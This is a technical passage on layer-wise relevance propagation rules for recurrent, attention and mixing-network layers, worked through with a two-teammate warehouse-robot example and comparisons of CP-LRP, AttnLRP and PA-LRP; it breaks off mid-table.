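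The freedom to choose v is also the theory's weak point. For h₁, the direction (1, 0, 0) assigns all 3 units to x₁, which belongs to agent 1, while the direction (0, 0, −1) leads to an equally valid reference point, (1, 2, 4), and assigns all 3 to agent 2. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that their formal requirements, conservation and positivity, do not determine which assignment is right, since a map that gives every pixel the same relevance satisfies both.

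Sixt and Landgraf extend this objection to whole networks. They prove that each reference point has to lie in the same linear piece of the network as the input. If the reference points stay fixed as the input moves within its piece, the result is the gradient times the difference between input and reference point, so the method is no steadier than the gradient it was meant to improve on. If the reference points move with the input, the method can produce any explanation, depending on how they move. Smooth non-linearities would remove the restriction to one piece, but each layer would then add a higher derivative, and the behaviour of these derivatives is poorly understood.

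They also checked where the usual rules place their reference points, using a small three-layer network with random weights and no positive biases. Over 1,000 inputs, the gradient at the reference point matched the gradient at the input in only 38.7% of cases for the gamma rule with γ = 1, while the theory requires 100%. An untrained network can refute a general guarantee, which was their aim, but it cannot show how misleading the maps of a trained policy are.

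Their other complaint, which is more worrying in practice, concerns z-plus maps. In 2020 Sixt, Granz and Landgraf had found that these maps could stay the same when they randomised the network's last layer. This happens because z-plus multiplies matrices with no negative entries, and the product soon depends very little on where the relevance started. Suppose each layer has two neurons, A and B. A sends 70% of its relevance to the A below it, and B sends 40% of its relevance there. After four layers, a map that starts at A puts 57.5% on the lowest A, and a map that starts at B puts 56.7% there. If the two starting neurons stood for "wait" and "drive on", the maps for those actions would look nearly identical.

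Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek disputed how much this matters. In 2022 they reported that z-plus maps highlighted the right objects for a network that answers questions about pictures, and suggested that the problem might dominate only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network and compared 1,000 maps. The maps changed with the question, but not visibly when computed for a wrong answer instead of the correct one. This network attaches an encoding of the question to every pair of image regions, which is how the question influences the map. A policy that attaches a teammate's message to its camera features has a similar structure, so its map may change with the message and still fail to explain the chosen action.

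The most useful answer has been to combine rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) used z-plus for convolutional layers and LRP-0 for the dense layers above them, and the resulting maps did change with the class. Sixt and Landgraf accept this but add that the dense layers can only rescale a fixed pattern, region by region, so the maps still ignore the later convolutional layers. Deep Taylor decomposition nevertheless remains in use. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Montavon, still presents it as the mathematical justification of LRP.

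Sixt and Landgraf's proofs seem to me decisive against treating the derivation as a certificate.

The rules may still work well, but only tests can show that. One test that takes little compute is to produce the maps for two actions and check that they differ by more than their scale. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, go further with single agents that play Atari games or control simulated bodies. They repeat their key LRP results with gradient and perturbation methods and compare them with the agents' behaviour. Sarpong and Commey say that a study should state its propagation rule, because the rule is one of the assumptions behind the map.

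### Element-wise functions and batch normalisation

The identity rule passes relevance unchanged through a function that acts on one neuron at a time, as the two-agent calculation did with ReLU. It suits functions that map zero to zero, such as ReLU and tanh. It works less well for the sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 when the weighted sum is zero, because the rule still attributes that output to the layer below.

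Batch normalisation also acts on one neuron at a time, but it adds a constant. During training it rescales each neuron's weighted sum z by the mean and spread of the current batch of examples. A trained network uses stored values instead, so the layer computes

y = g(z − m)/s + d

where m is the stored mean, s the stored spread, and g and d are learnt constants. This is a linear function, and the analyst can fold it into the dense or convolutional layer before it. The new weights are gwᵢⱼ/s and the new bias is g(bⱼ − m)/s + d. The network's outputs stay the same, and the merged layer needs only one rule.

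Skipping the merge changes the map. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to a sum of 10, the stored mean is 9, s and g are 1, and d is 0, so that y = 1. In the merged layer, LRP-0 assigns relevances of 6 and 4 to the inputs and −9 to the bias. If the identity rule is applied to the normalisation instead, the inputs receive 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio is the same, but the neuron counts a tenth as much relative to its neighbours. Merging keeps LRP-0 equal to gradient times input and makes the large bias visible. The network also has to be in evaluation mode, because in training mode the output for one robot depends on the other examples in the batch.

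### Recurrent layers and gates

A common recurrent unit in agents' policies, the long short-term memory (LSTM), keeps a cell state c, which it updates at each step:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜqₜ, yₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

The candidate qₜ is a tanh of a weighted sum of the new input and the previous output yₜ₋₁. The forget gate fₜ, input gate iₜ and output gate oₜ are sigmoids of similar sums, so they lie between 0 and 1 and control how much of a signal passes. LRP treats each time step as another layer. The epsilon rule handles the weighted sums and the addition in cₜ, but the products of a gate and a signal need a separate rule.

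In 2017, Arras and co-workers proposed a rule for recurrent layers that assigns all the relevance of a gate-signal product to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* supports this rule with Deep Taylor decomposition. If the product is sigmoid(z_g) × tanh(z_s), the nearest reference point keeps z_g and sets z_s to zero. The slope with respect to the gate at that point contains the factor tanh(0) = 0, so the gate's share is zero. The signal's share matches the full product only if the signal is linear or a ReLU, because the expansion ignores the flattening of tanh.

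Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested the rule on a task where the correct explanation is known. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to subtract the second of two numbers in a sequence from the first. A good explanation should give the first number relevance proportional to its value, the second number relevance proportional to minus its value, and the rest of the sequence no relevance.

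| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% | −100% | 100% |
| Signal takes all | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| Leave-one-out | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |
| Equal split between gate and signal | 7.7% | −28.9% | 42.3% |
| Split in proportion to their weighted sums | 3.1% | −8.4% | 15.0% |

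Leave-one-out probably fails here because the networks were trained only on inputs with two numbers and did not learn to handle one. The same could happen with an agent that always received its teammate's messages during training.

On film reviews, Arras and colleagues removed up to three words per sentence, most relevant first, and measured the loss of accuracy. They scaled the results so that random removal scored 0 and removal guided by leave-one-out on the probabilities scored 100. Signal-takes-all scored 97, gradient times input 66 and the proportional split 15. Gradient times input had been almost as good as signal-takes-all in the subtraction test, so signal-takes-all showed a clear advantage only on the larger network.

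The rule that gives gates no relevance can miss inputs that act through them, as *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* found in a reinforcement-learning task. An agent moves along a line and collects coins, which count only if it has already picked up a moneybag. An LSTM learnt to predict the final return. Under this rule, the map showed the coins but missed the moneybag entirely, because the moneybag acted by opening the input gate for later coins. Rules that gave the gates a share of the relevance detected the moneybag, although a little relevance stayed in the cell. A teammate's message could work in the same way. For example, "The shelf has fallen" might open a gate that lets the robot's later camera readings count, and the map would then credit only the camera. The rule also gave worse results on the arithmetic task when the LSTM had more memory cells, which suggests that gates sometimes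 store information.

Old messages can also fade because each step back in time multiplies their relevance by the forget gate, apart from what flows through other connections. With a gate of 0.9, about 35% is left after ten steps, and with 0.5, about 0.1%. This fading is usually correct, because the message's contribution to the cell state has shrunk by the same factor.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a smaller alternative with one state:

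hₜ = (1 − uₜ)hₜ₋₁ + uₜqₜ

Here uₜ is the update gate, and a reset gate scales hₜ₋₁ inside the candidate qₜ. The same rules apply. If hₜ₋₁ = 0.8, qₜ = −0.5 and uₜ = 0.25, the new state is 0.6 − 0.125 = 0.475. When that state has a relevance of 0.475, the old state receives 0.6 and the candidate receives −0.125. The epsilon rule then divides the candidate's share between the new input and the old state. The update gate receives no relevance, even though it determines how much the old state and the candidate each contribute.

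### Default rules by layer

These defaults draw on results from images, text and single agents, and on the calculations for the two-agent network.

| Layer | Default rule | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | LRP-0 or epsilon with a small ε | Shares are many times larger than the output, or the bias absorbs most of it |
| Hidden dense layer | Epsilon, or gamma with a small γ | A teammate's share changes sign when γ changes |
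| Convolutional layer | Gamma; z-plus only if signs do not matter | Maps for two actions differ only in scale |
| ReLU or tanh | Identity | The function does not turn zero into zero, as with a sigmoid |
| Batch normalisation | Merge with the neighbouring linear layer, then use that layer's rule | The merged bias absorbs far more than the neuron's output |
| First layer, real-valued inputs | Epsilon for messages and other signed questions; otherwise w-squared | Relevance stays the same whatever a message contains |
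| First layer, bounded inputs | Bounded-input rule; epsilon for signed questions | A teammate that lowered the score receives a positive share |
| Sums inside an LSTM or GRU | Epsilon | An old message has almost no relevance, but changing it changes the action |
| Product of gate and signal | Signal takes all | An input has no relevance, but removing it changes the action |

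## Rules for attention layers

Attention scales signals much as the gates of an LSTM do, but it handles many signals at once, so it can combine messages from any number of teammates. Attention is also the central layer of the transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. The rules for dense layers cover most of a transformer, but they fail on the softmax inside attention, on products of two computed quantities and on layer normalisation. Researchers have developed rules for these operations and tested them on text, images and molecules, but none of the tests below involved a team of agents.

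### How an agent attends to its teammates

Suppose the warehouse robot receives a message vector mᵢ from each teammate i. The attention layer multiplies the robot's own features x by a learnt matrix to obtain a query q. It multiplies each message by two other matrices to obtain a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ:

q = W_Q x, kᵢ = W_K mᵢ, vᵢ = W_V mᵢ

A value in this sense is the vector that a message contributes to the output, not an expected return. The layer then compares the query with every key and uses the results to weight the values:

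zᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d

sᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

o = Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ

The dot products zᵢ are called logits, and d is the dimension of the key vectors. The softmax in the second line turns the logits into attention weights sᵢ, which are positive and add up to 1. Training can shape the matrices so that a logit is large when, for example, the robot is about to enter an aisle and the message concerns that aisle.

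Most networks run several of these calculations, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own matrices, and a linear layer combines their outputs. The network usually also adds the attention layer's input to its output through a residual connection. The epsilon rule applies to both the linear layer and this addition.

The following example has two teammates with logits ln 3 (about 1.10) and 0, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Each value is a single number, 4 for teammate 1 and −4 for teammate 2, and the output is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. This output is the robot's score for "wait", so the relevance to divide is also 2. The layer is made up, and the figures derived from it are not published results.

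Attention weights alone do not explain the robot's score for an action. They show that the robot attended mostly to teammate 1, but because they are always positive, they cannot show that teammate 2's message lowered the score. They are also the same for every action the robot could take.

### Where the older rules break

The epsilon rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum of inputs multiplied by fixed weights. In the product s₁v₁, both factors depend on the messages, so neither is a fixed weight. If we hold the attention weights constant to compute the values' relevance, and then hold the values constant to compute the weights' relevance, the values receive 3 and −1, and so do the weights. The total relevance doubles from 2 to 4. Achtibat and colleagues prove that this doubling always occurs if ε is negligible, so a chain of ten such products would multiply the relevance by 1,024.

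The softmax causes a different problem because it does not map zero to zero. If all N logits are zero, every weight is 1/N. In the example, teammate 2's weight is 0.25 although its logit is 0. Suppose the identity rule passes a relevance of −0.5 from that weight to the logit. The next step divides this relevance among the terms of the dot product in proportion to their contributions. If the terms are 1 and −1 and ε is one millionth, they receive about −500,000 and 500,000. Achtibat and colleagues found such explosions in practice. For one question to the language model LLaMA 2, the identity rule produced relevances with magnitudes around 10¹⁵, while methods that avoid the problem kept them between −4 and 4.

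Layer normalisation rescales a vector so that its entries have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + δ)

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by √(Var(x) + δ), where the tiny constant δ prevents division by zero. The learnt scaling and bias that usually follow are linear and pose no difficulty. The division causes a problem because multiplying all the inputs by ten leaves the output almost unchanged. For example, the vector (3, 1) becomes (1, −1), and so does (30, 10). The gradient is practically zero for such a vector, so gradient times input assigns practically nothing to either entry, even though the first output is 1. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) proves that only a fraction δ/(Var(x) + δ) of the relevance gets through. With a variance of 1 and δ of one millionth, that is about a millionth.

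### Early attempts

Yanzhuo Ding and co-workers first applied LRP to attention in 2017, to explain a translation network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) lists the rules it takes from that work. Matrix multiplication follows LRP-0, activation functions are ignored, and each factor in a product of single numbers receives a share of the relevance in proportion to its value.

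The proportional split has an obvious weakness because it depends on how the factors are scaled. For 0.75 × 4, the attention weight receives 0.75/4.75, or 16%, of the relevance, and the value receives 84%. If the network made its values ten times larger and divided by ten afterwards, it would compute the same function, but the attention weight would receive less than 2%. The split is also undefined for factors such as 2 and −2, because the denominator is zero. Achtibat and colleagues understand Ding's treatment of the attention product to be plain LRP-0 and object that it breaks conservation.

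Voita and colleagues stopped the backward pass at the attention heads because they did not need relevance for the input words. They added up the relevance of each head's outputs for the word the model scored highest, then averaged over a set of sentences. In every layer, a few heads were far more relevant than the rest. The most relevant head in the first layer pointed to the rarest words in a sentence. It spread its attention fairly widely, so ranking heads by their largest weights would have missed it. To check the ranking another way, the researchers trained the English–Russian model to switch off heads it could do without, and it switched off the specialised heads last. Removing 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, which processes the source sentence, lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by only 0.15 points. The same procedure could rank the heads with which an agent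 attends to its teammates.

Explaining the inputs requires rules for the whole layer. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), by Voita, Sennrich and Titov, extends LRP to attention, where the original method does not apply directly. It uses the z-plus rule for matrix products and approximates the softmax by a linear function, dividing the constant term equally among the logits. This again sends relevance to logits of zero. In the example, teammate 2's logit would receive a small share that the next step could not safely divide.

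*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, rescales the relevances of the two factors in each matrix product so that they sum to the correct total. It then combines the relevances with gradients to weight the attention maps of all layers. Achtibat and colleagues object that the result approximates a mean squared relevance, not relevance itself, and that it can't show evidence against an output. They left both methods out of their main comparison because the methods were numerically unstable in preliminary experiments.

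### CP-LRP

Ali and colleagues began by measuring how far gradient times input is from conserving relevance in an attention head. In the two-teammate example, the values receive 3 and −1, which already add up to the output of 2. But the gradient also flows through the logits, where it assigns

zᵢsᵢ(vᵢ − o)

to each teammate. This is ln 3 × 0.75 × (4 − 2), or about 1.65, for teammate 1, and 0 for teammate 2. Since a logit is the product of a query and a key, both receive that amount in full, and the total comes to about 5.30 for an output of 2. Ali and colleagues show that, in general, the excess is twice the covariance between the logits and the vectors being averaged. It is large when the robot attends most to the messages that raise the output most. Heads that have learnt to do this well are therefore the ones that gradient times input overstates.

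Their solution is to treat the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. Attention is then a linear layer with weights sᵢ, and LRP-0 applies to each entry p of the output vector:

R(vᵢₚ) = [sᵢvᵢₚ / oₚ] R(oₚ)

The teammates receive relevance of 3 and −1, and the queries and keys receive none. For layer normalisation, the method treats the square root in the denominator as a constant, which makes the operation linear. For example, the vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so the first output is (3 − 2)/1 = 1. The entry 3 contributes half of itself and the entry 1 contributes minus half of itself, so they receive 1.5 and −0.5.

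Ali and colleagues call the method "LRP (AH+LN)", for attention heads and layer normalisation, but later work calls it CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It needs almost no new code. The programmer marks the attention weights and the layer normalisation denominators as constants, using PyTorch's detach function, and then computes gradient times input. Treating the attention weights as constants is the attention version of the signal-takes-all rule for LSTM gates, and Ali and colleagues cite the LSTM work in support of it.

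CP-LRP was close to conservation on two networks, one that classified film reviews and one that classified handwritten digits. Its relevances summed to nearly the network's output, and the remaining gap probably came from biases in linear layers. With gradient times input, the sums for the digits were almost anticorrelated with the output.

They also tested each rule separately. Starting from an empty text, they added words back in order of relevance and measured how strongly the model predicted the correct class along the way. Higher scores are better.

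| Rules in use | SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | TweetEval (emotions in tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| Normalisation rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 |
| Both (CP-LRP) | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement comes from the normalisation rule. On the IMDB reviews, the attention rule alone made the score slightly worse. Anyone who adapts LRP to a transformer policy should therefore handle layer normalisation first, as there is only modest evidence for holding the attention weights constant.

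### AttnLRP

CP-LRP explains how the robot used the messages it attended to, but not why it attended to them. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al.) also propagates relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys. This requires a rule for products and one for the softmax, both derived with a Taylor expansion.

For a product f = sv, a first-order expansion at the actual inputs gives each factor its value times its slope, which is sv in both cases. The two terms add up to 2sv, so the expansion also has a constant of −sv. Dividing that constant equally between the factors leaves each with half of f. Shapley values give the same split if an absent factor counts as zero, because the product is then zero unless both factors are present, which makes their contributions equal. With N factors, each receives 1/N of the relevance.

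Attention adds up such products over the teammates. The epsilon rule first divides the relevance of an output among the products, and each product then splits its share equally:

R(vᵢₚ) = ½ [sᵢvᵢₚ / oₚ] R(oₚ)

R(sᵢ) = ½ Σₚ [sᵢvᵢₚ / oₚ] R(oₚ)

The relevance of an attention weight is a sum over p because the weight multiplies every entry of the value vector. Implementations add the usual stabiliser to the denominators.

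For the softmax, the slope of the weight sⱼ with respect to its own logit is sⱼ(1 − sⱼ), and with respect to any other logit zᵢ it is −sⱼsᵢ. The rule multiplies the slope by the logit and by R(sⱼ)/sⱼ, the relevance per unit of output. The weight sⱼ therefore passes zⱼ(1 − sⱼ)R(sⱼ) to its own logit and −zᵢsᵢR(sⱼ) to each of the others. Adding up what logit i receives from all the weights gives the softmax rule:

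R(zᵢ) = zᵢ(R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

These relevances generally do not sum to the incoming relevance. The constant term of the linear approximation absorbs the difference. Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss by arguing that the softmax has something like a built-in bias, since it outputs 1/N even when all N logits are zero. The factor zᵢ also removes the instability described above, because a logit of zero receives no relevance.

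A logit is a sum of products of query and key entries, so the product rule applies again and gives half of the logit's relevance to the query and half to the key. For layer normalisation, AttnLRP applies the epsilon rule to the subtraction of the mean and the identity rule to the division, which gives the same result as treating the denominator as a constant. Achtibat and colleagues justify this treatment with a Taylor expansion at zero, whereas Ali and colleagues presented it as a practical fix. The identity rule also covers the simpler normalisation in many language models, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

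### The two rule sets on the same two teammates

The example's products are 3 and −1. Under AttnLRP the values receive 1.5 and −0.5, and the attention weights receive the same amounts, which add up to 1. The softmax rule then gives

R(z₁) = ln 3 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1) ≈ 0.82

R(z₂) = 0 × (−0.5 − 0.25 × 1) = 0

The remaining 0.18 is absorbed relevance. The first logit divides its 0.82 equally between the robot's query and teammate 1's key.

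Now subtract ln 3 from both logits, which makes them 0 and −ln 3. The softmax ignores such shifts, so the weights are still 0.75 and 0.25 and the output is still 2. The relevance of the logits changes, however:

R(z₁) = 0 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1) = 0

R(z₂) = −ln 3 × (−0.5 − 0.25 × 1) ≈ 0.82

The whole 0.82 has moved from teammate 1's logit to teammate 2's.

| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | AttnLRP after the shift |
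|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate 1's value | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Teammate 1's key | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Teammate 2's value | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Teammate 2's key | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Robot's query | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Absorbed | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Such a shift is easy to produce, because any component that all the keys share adds the same amount to every logit. Larger shifts have larger effects: if we add 10 to the original logits, they receive relevance of about 8.3 and −7.5, which still add up to 0.82. The shift changes how relevance is divided among the teammates' keys, but not the total that passes through the softmax or the query's half of it. An analyst can check how much this matters for a particular policy by subtracting the average logit and running the backward pass again. In the example, both logits would then receive 0.41.

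The extra path is still useful, because some messages act only by drawing attention. Suppose a third teammate joins with a logit of ln 4 and a value of 0. The weights become 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, and the output falls from 2 to 1. CP-LRP gives the third teammate a relevance of 0, because it adds nothing to the weighted sum. AttnLRP gives its logit a relevance of about −0.35, and the negative sign correctly shows that it lowered the output. But the sign can change if the same constant is added to every logit. If all three logits were lower by 2, the third teammate's would be about −0.61, and its relevance would be about +0.15.

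AttnLRP absorbs a lot of relevance when an agent attends almost entirely to one teammate. With logits of 10 and 0 and the same values, teammate 1 has a weight of more than 0.9999 and the output is almost 4. Teammate 1's value receives a relevance of about 2. The logits receive only about 0.002, because the softmax is so flat at this point that a small change in a logit has almost no effect. Nearly all of the other half of the relevance is therefore absorbed. CP-LRP would give teammate 1's value the full 4. Under AttnLRP, messages that pass through a very focused head can therefore look half as important as information that reaches the output by another route, such as the residual connection. Adding up the input relevances is also not a valid test of AttnLRP code unless the analyst records how much each softmax absorbs.

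The equal split also lacks implementation invariance, the property that networks computing the same function get the same explanation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the function x₁x₂x₃, which equals 24 for inputs 2, 3 and 4. A network that first multiplies x₁ by x₂ gives the three inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while one that first multiplies x₂ by x₃ gives them 12, 6 and 6. You and colleagues also built two versions of a small digit-recognition attention network without a softmax, using the same trained weights and changing only the order of matrix multiplication. The AttnLRP maps of the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, whereas an invariant method would give 1. They could not repeat this test on ordinary attention, because the softmax between the two multiplications fixes their order.

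Agents that communicate can have this problem even with a softmax. Some networks multiply each message by a gate that switches the sender on or off, which makes the product gate × weight × value. If the code multiplies the gate and the value first, the value receives a quarter of the relevance. If it multiplies the gate and the weight first, the value receives half. Holding both the gate and the weight constant, as CP-LRP would, gives the value all of the relevance in either order.

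### Relevance that belongs to positions

Attention on its own ignores order, so the weighted sum stays the same if two teammates' messages swap places. Language models need word order, so they add positional encoding, which feeds the position of each token (a word or part of a word) into the calculation. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier rules lose the relevance that belongs to these positions. It proposes additional rules, called PA-LRP (positional-aware LRP), that treat each token's input as a pair of content and position.

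Some models add a position vector Pᵢ to the token's content vector Eᵢ before the first layer. The new rule is then simply the epsilon rule for a sum:

R(Pᵢ) = [Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Eᵢ + ε)] R(Pᵢ + Eᵢ)

The calculation is separate for each entry of the vectors. In three sizes of the image model DeiT, between 9% and 22% of the relevance went to positions. Counting only the content vectors omits this share. Ali and colleagues had avoided the loss by summing the relevance of the combined vector, so for this kind of encoding the new rule mainly separates the relevance of content from that of position.

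The rules add more for models that insert position inside every attention layer. The common technique there is rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so that their dot product depends on the distance between the tokens. AttnLRP treats the rotation as a constant and sends all the relevance to the unrotated query or key. PA-LRP treats it as a second factor, and the equal split gives it half:

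R(rotationᵢ) = ½ R(rotated queryᵢ) + ½ R(rotated keyᵢ)

If the two-teammate layer used rotary encoding, the 0.41 that reached the robot's query would split equally between the query's content and its position, about 0.21 each. The key's relevance would split the same way. The method stores each layer's positional relevance separately. At the end, it adds the positional relevance from all layers to the token's content relevance, counting only the positive parts of both.

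Bakish and colleagues illustrate what the older rules miss with a very small model whose attention depends only on distance and whose values are all the same constant, so its output depends only on position. The older rules give every token zero relevance, while the new ones assign some relevance to the positions. Something similar could happen with an agent that has learnt to follow the most recent message in its prompt, whatever its wording. Each position's relevance stays attached to its token, so the analyst can still add it up by message and therefore by sender.

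PA-LRP also has a rule for ALiBi, a positional encoding that adds a term proportional to the distance i − j to each attention logit. It uses the epsilon rule to separate this term's relevance from that of the rest of the logit, then divides the term's relevance between positions i and j. This division seems unwise, because neighbouring tokens at positions 100 and 99 would receive 100 and −99 times the term's relevance, although only the distance of 1 affects the model. The published formula also omits the minus sign, so its shares do not add up to the total. Keeping the distance as a single item would avoid both problems.

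The experiments compare PA-LRP with AttnLRP and with a variant that uses only positional relevance. The main language test adds tokens back in order of relevance and measures the squared difference between the model's scores for the partial and full texts. Smaller differences are better.

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positions only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
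| LLaMA 2-7B with compressed weights, film reviews | 11.35 | 10.73 | 10.14 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple-choice questions | 66.40 | 61.01 | 61.29 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next-token prediction | 41.70 | 40.54 | 40.47 |

PA-LRP improves on AttnLRP by 3% to 39%. The paper reports 51% for Tiny-LLaMA, but that figure matches the positions-only variant. When the researchers instead removed tokens from the full text, least relevant first, PA-LRP was slightly worse than AttnLRP on Tiny-LLaMA, at 4.08 against 4.03. On DeiT, PA-LRP was better at finding the unimportant parts of a picture but worse in half the comparisons at finding the most important parts.

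Positions alone do surprisingly well, since they contain none of the words. A token's positional relevance still depends on how much the model attended to it, which may be why it works. Without the separate, positive-only sums of relevance for each layer, PA-LRP on LLaMA 2-7B was worse than AttnLRP on three of the four reported measures, so some of the gain may come from the summation and not from the positional rules.

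The final map has no negative values, so it has the same limitation as a z-plus map. It also no longer sums to the output. An analyst who needs signs can keep the positional rules and sum positive and negative relevance together, but Bakish and colleagues' results are not evidence that this version works.

### Choosing a rule set

CP-LRP is the better starting point for finding which teammate's message raised or lowered a score when an agent attends to a handful of teammates. It keeps the sign of each contribution, its results don't change if a constant is added to all the logits, and it takes a few lines of code. Its main risk is missing a message that affects the score only by redirecting attention, because it holds the attention weights constant. In a BERT language model that classified film reviews, it also agreed with leave-one-out scores at least as well as AttnLRP did, and You et al.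 found that holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and later layers.

AttnLRP suits questions about the attention itself, such as which part of the robot's own observation made it attend to teammate 1. CP-LRP cannot answer these because it gives queries and keys no relevance. AttnLRP is also a reasonable default for large language models, where it did better than CP-LRP in Achtibat and colleagues' own tests of faithfulness. Its advantage was largest in a model with additional softmax functions and products outside its attention layers. These results conflict with the LSTM results in the previous section, where splitting relevance equally between gate and signal did far worse than giving it all to the signal. Attention weights may carry more information than those gates did, and the softmax rule also redistributes or absorbs the weights' half of the relevance instead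 of passing it on unchanged. Neither explanation has been tested on agents, so the choice between AttnLRP and CP-LRP has to be based on tests of the policy in question.

Agents that use a vision transformer, which applies attention to patches of an image, need a different combination of rules. Achtibat and colleagues found that the epsilon rule produces noisy maps in these networks, and they recommend the gamma rule for the linear and convolutional layers outside the attention module. If computing time matters, they suggest skipping the softmax as CP-LRP does, since the difference in faithfulness was small. They saw no noise in language models and used the epsilon rule there. For a robot that has a camera and receives text messages, this would mean using the gamma rule in the image encoder and the epsilon rule in the part that reads the messages.

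PA-LRP is worth the extra work when the order of the input could matter, as in a long prompt that contains messages from several agents. It adds little when an agent's network receives teammates' messages as an unordered set.

If CP-LRP and AttnLRP disagree about a teammate, a leave-one-out score can help, although it may match neither map. In the two-teammate example, masking teammate 1 moves all the attention to teammate 2 and lowers the score by 6, from 2 to −4. Teammate 1's share is only 3 under CP-LRP and 1.91 under AttnLRP, counting the value and key together. Masking teammate 2 raises the score by 2, while its share is −1 under CP-LRP and −0.5 under AttnLRP. Both rule sets get the signs right here, but they understate how much the score depends on each message because they divide the output at the current attention weights and ignore how attention would shift if a message were masked.

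## Designing a rule for an operation that has none

The default rules cover the layers that most networks share. Networks for teams also contain less common operations, such as a mixing network, which multiplies the agents' values by weights computed from the state, or a gate that scales a teammate's message. An analyst who needs a rule for one of these can follow the steps that led to the rules for LSTM gates and attention:

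1. Write the operation as a formula, and mark which quantities the network computes anew for each input and which are fixed after training.
2. Decide which computed inputs carry evidence for the output and which only route evidence from elsewhere.
3. Replace each non-linear part by a straight line, so that every input has its own term.
4. Decide whether a bias, or a constant left over from the line, keeps its share of the relevance.
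5. Check that the shares and the absorbed relevance add up to the output, and that no share grows without limit when a denominator is close to zero.
6. Implement the rule as a change to the backward pass.
7. Test it on a case with a known answer.

Xiong and colleagues give each input one coefficient to express whether it is treated as evidence or routing. Inputs that the network adds together all have a coefficient of 1. When the network multiplies a gate by a signal, the gate typically gets 0 and the signal 1. Leaving both at 1 would divide the relevance in proportion to the two weighted sums, and that split did worst on the LSTM subtraction task.

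The straight line is commonly either a tangent or a chord. The tangent touches the function ρ at the actual input z, so the input's term is the slope times z, which leads to gradient times input. The chord connects the function's values at zero and z, so the input's term is ρ(z) − ρ(0), which leads to the identity rule if ρ(0) is zero.

A known-answer case can be a tiny network with hand-set weights, or a task where the analyst has decided what matters. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, simulated time series in which each variable depended on known past values of others. They trained a transformer to predict the next values, averaged the absolute relevance of each past value over many samples, and took the highest-scoring ones as causes. This recovered the true links about as well as specialised algorithms did, or better. A similar test for a team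 would be a simulated warehouse in which each robot needs one particular teammate's message. That test would also have to check the signs of the relevance scores, which are lost when absolute values are taken.

### A rule for a mixing network

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known mixing network in *QMIX*. It has one hidden layer of 32 neurons:

Q_tot = Σₖ vₖ(s) · ELU(Σᵢ Wᵢₖ(s) Qᵢ + bₖ(s)) + c(s)

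Here Qᵢ is agent i's value for its chosen action and s is the state. ELU leaves positive sums unchanged and turns a negative sum z into exp(z) − 1. Small separate networks called hypernetworks compute all the weights and biases from the state. Each hypernetwork for weights is a linear layer followed by the absolute value, so the weights can't be negative. The biases can have either sign, and the final one, c(s), comes from a two-layer network with a ReLU.

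A one-layer version is enough to show the choices. Suppose the state produces weights of 2 and 0.5 and a bias of 1, and the agents' values are 1 and 4:

Q_tot = 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 5

If the analyst wants to know how much of the 5 came through each agent's value, the weights should stay fixed, because they convert the agents' values into the team's value and the agents cannot change them at that moment. Each agent then receives 2, for a total of 4. Setting either agent's value to zero also lowers the team value by 2.

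If the question is what in the whole situation made the team value equal to 5, the state should also get credit for the weights. The equal split from AttnLRP then gives half of each product to the agent's value and half to the weight, so the agents share 2 and the weights get 2.

The bias of 1 also comes from the state, so the analyst can pass it on to the state instead of treating it as absorbed. Spreading it over the agents would credit them with something their values did not influence. If the analyst only wants to compare the agents, reporting the bias on a separate line is simplest.

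| Recipient | Weights fixed, bias separate | Weights fixed, bias to state | Equal split, bias to state | Plain gradient times input |
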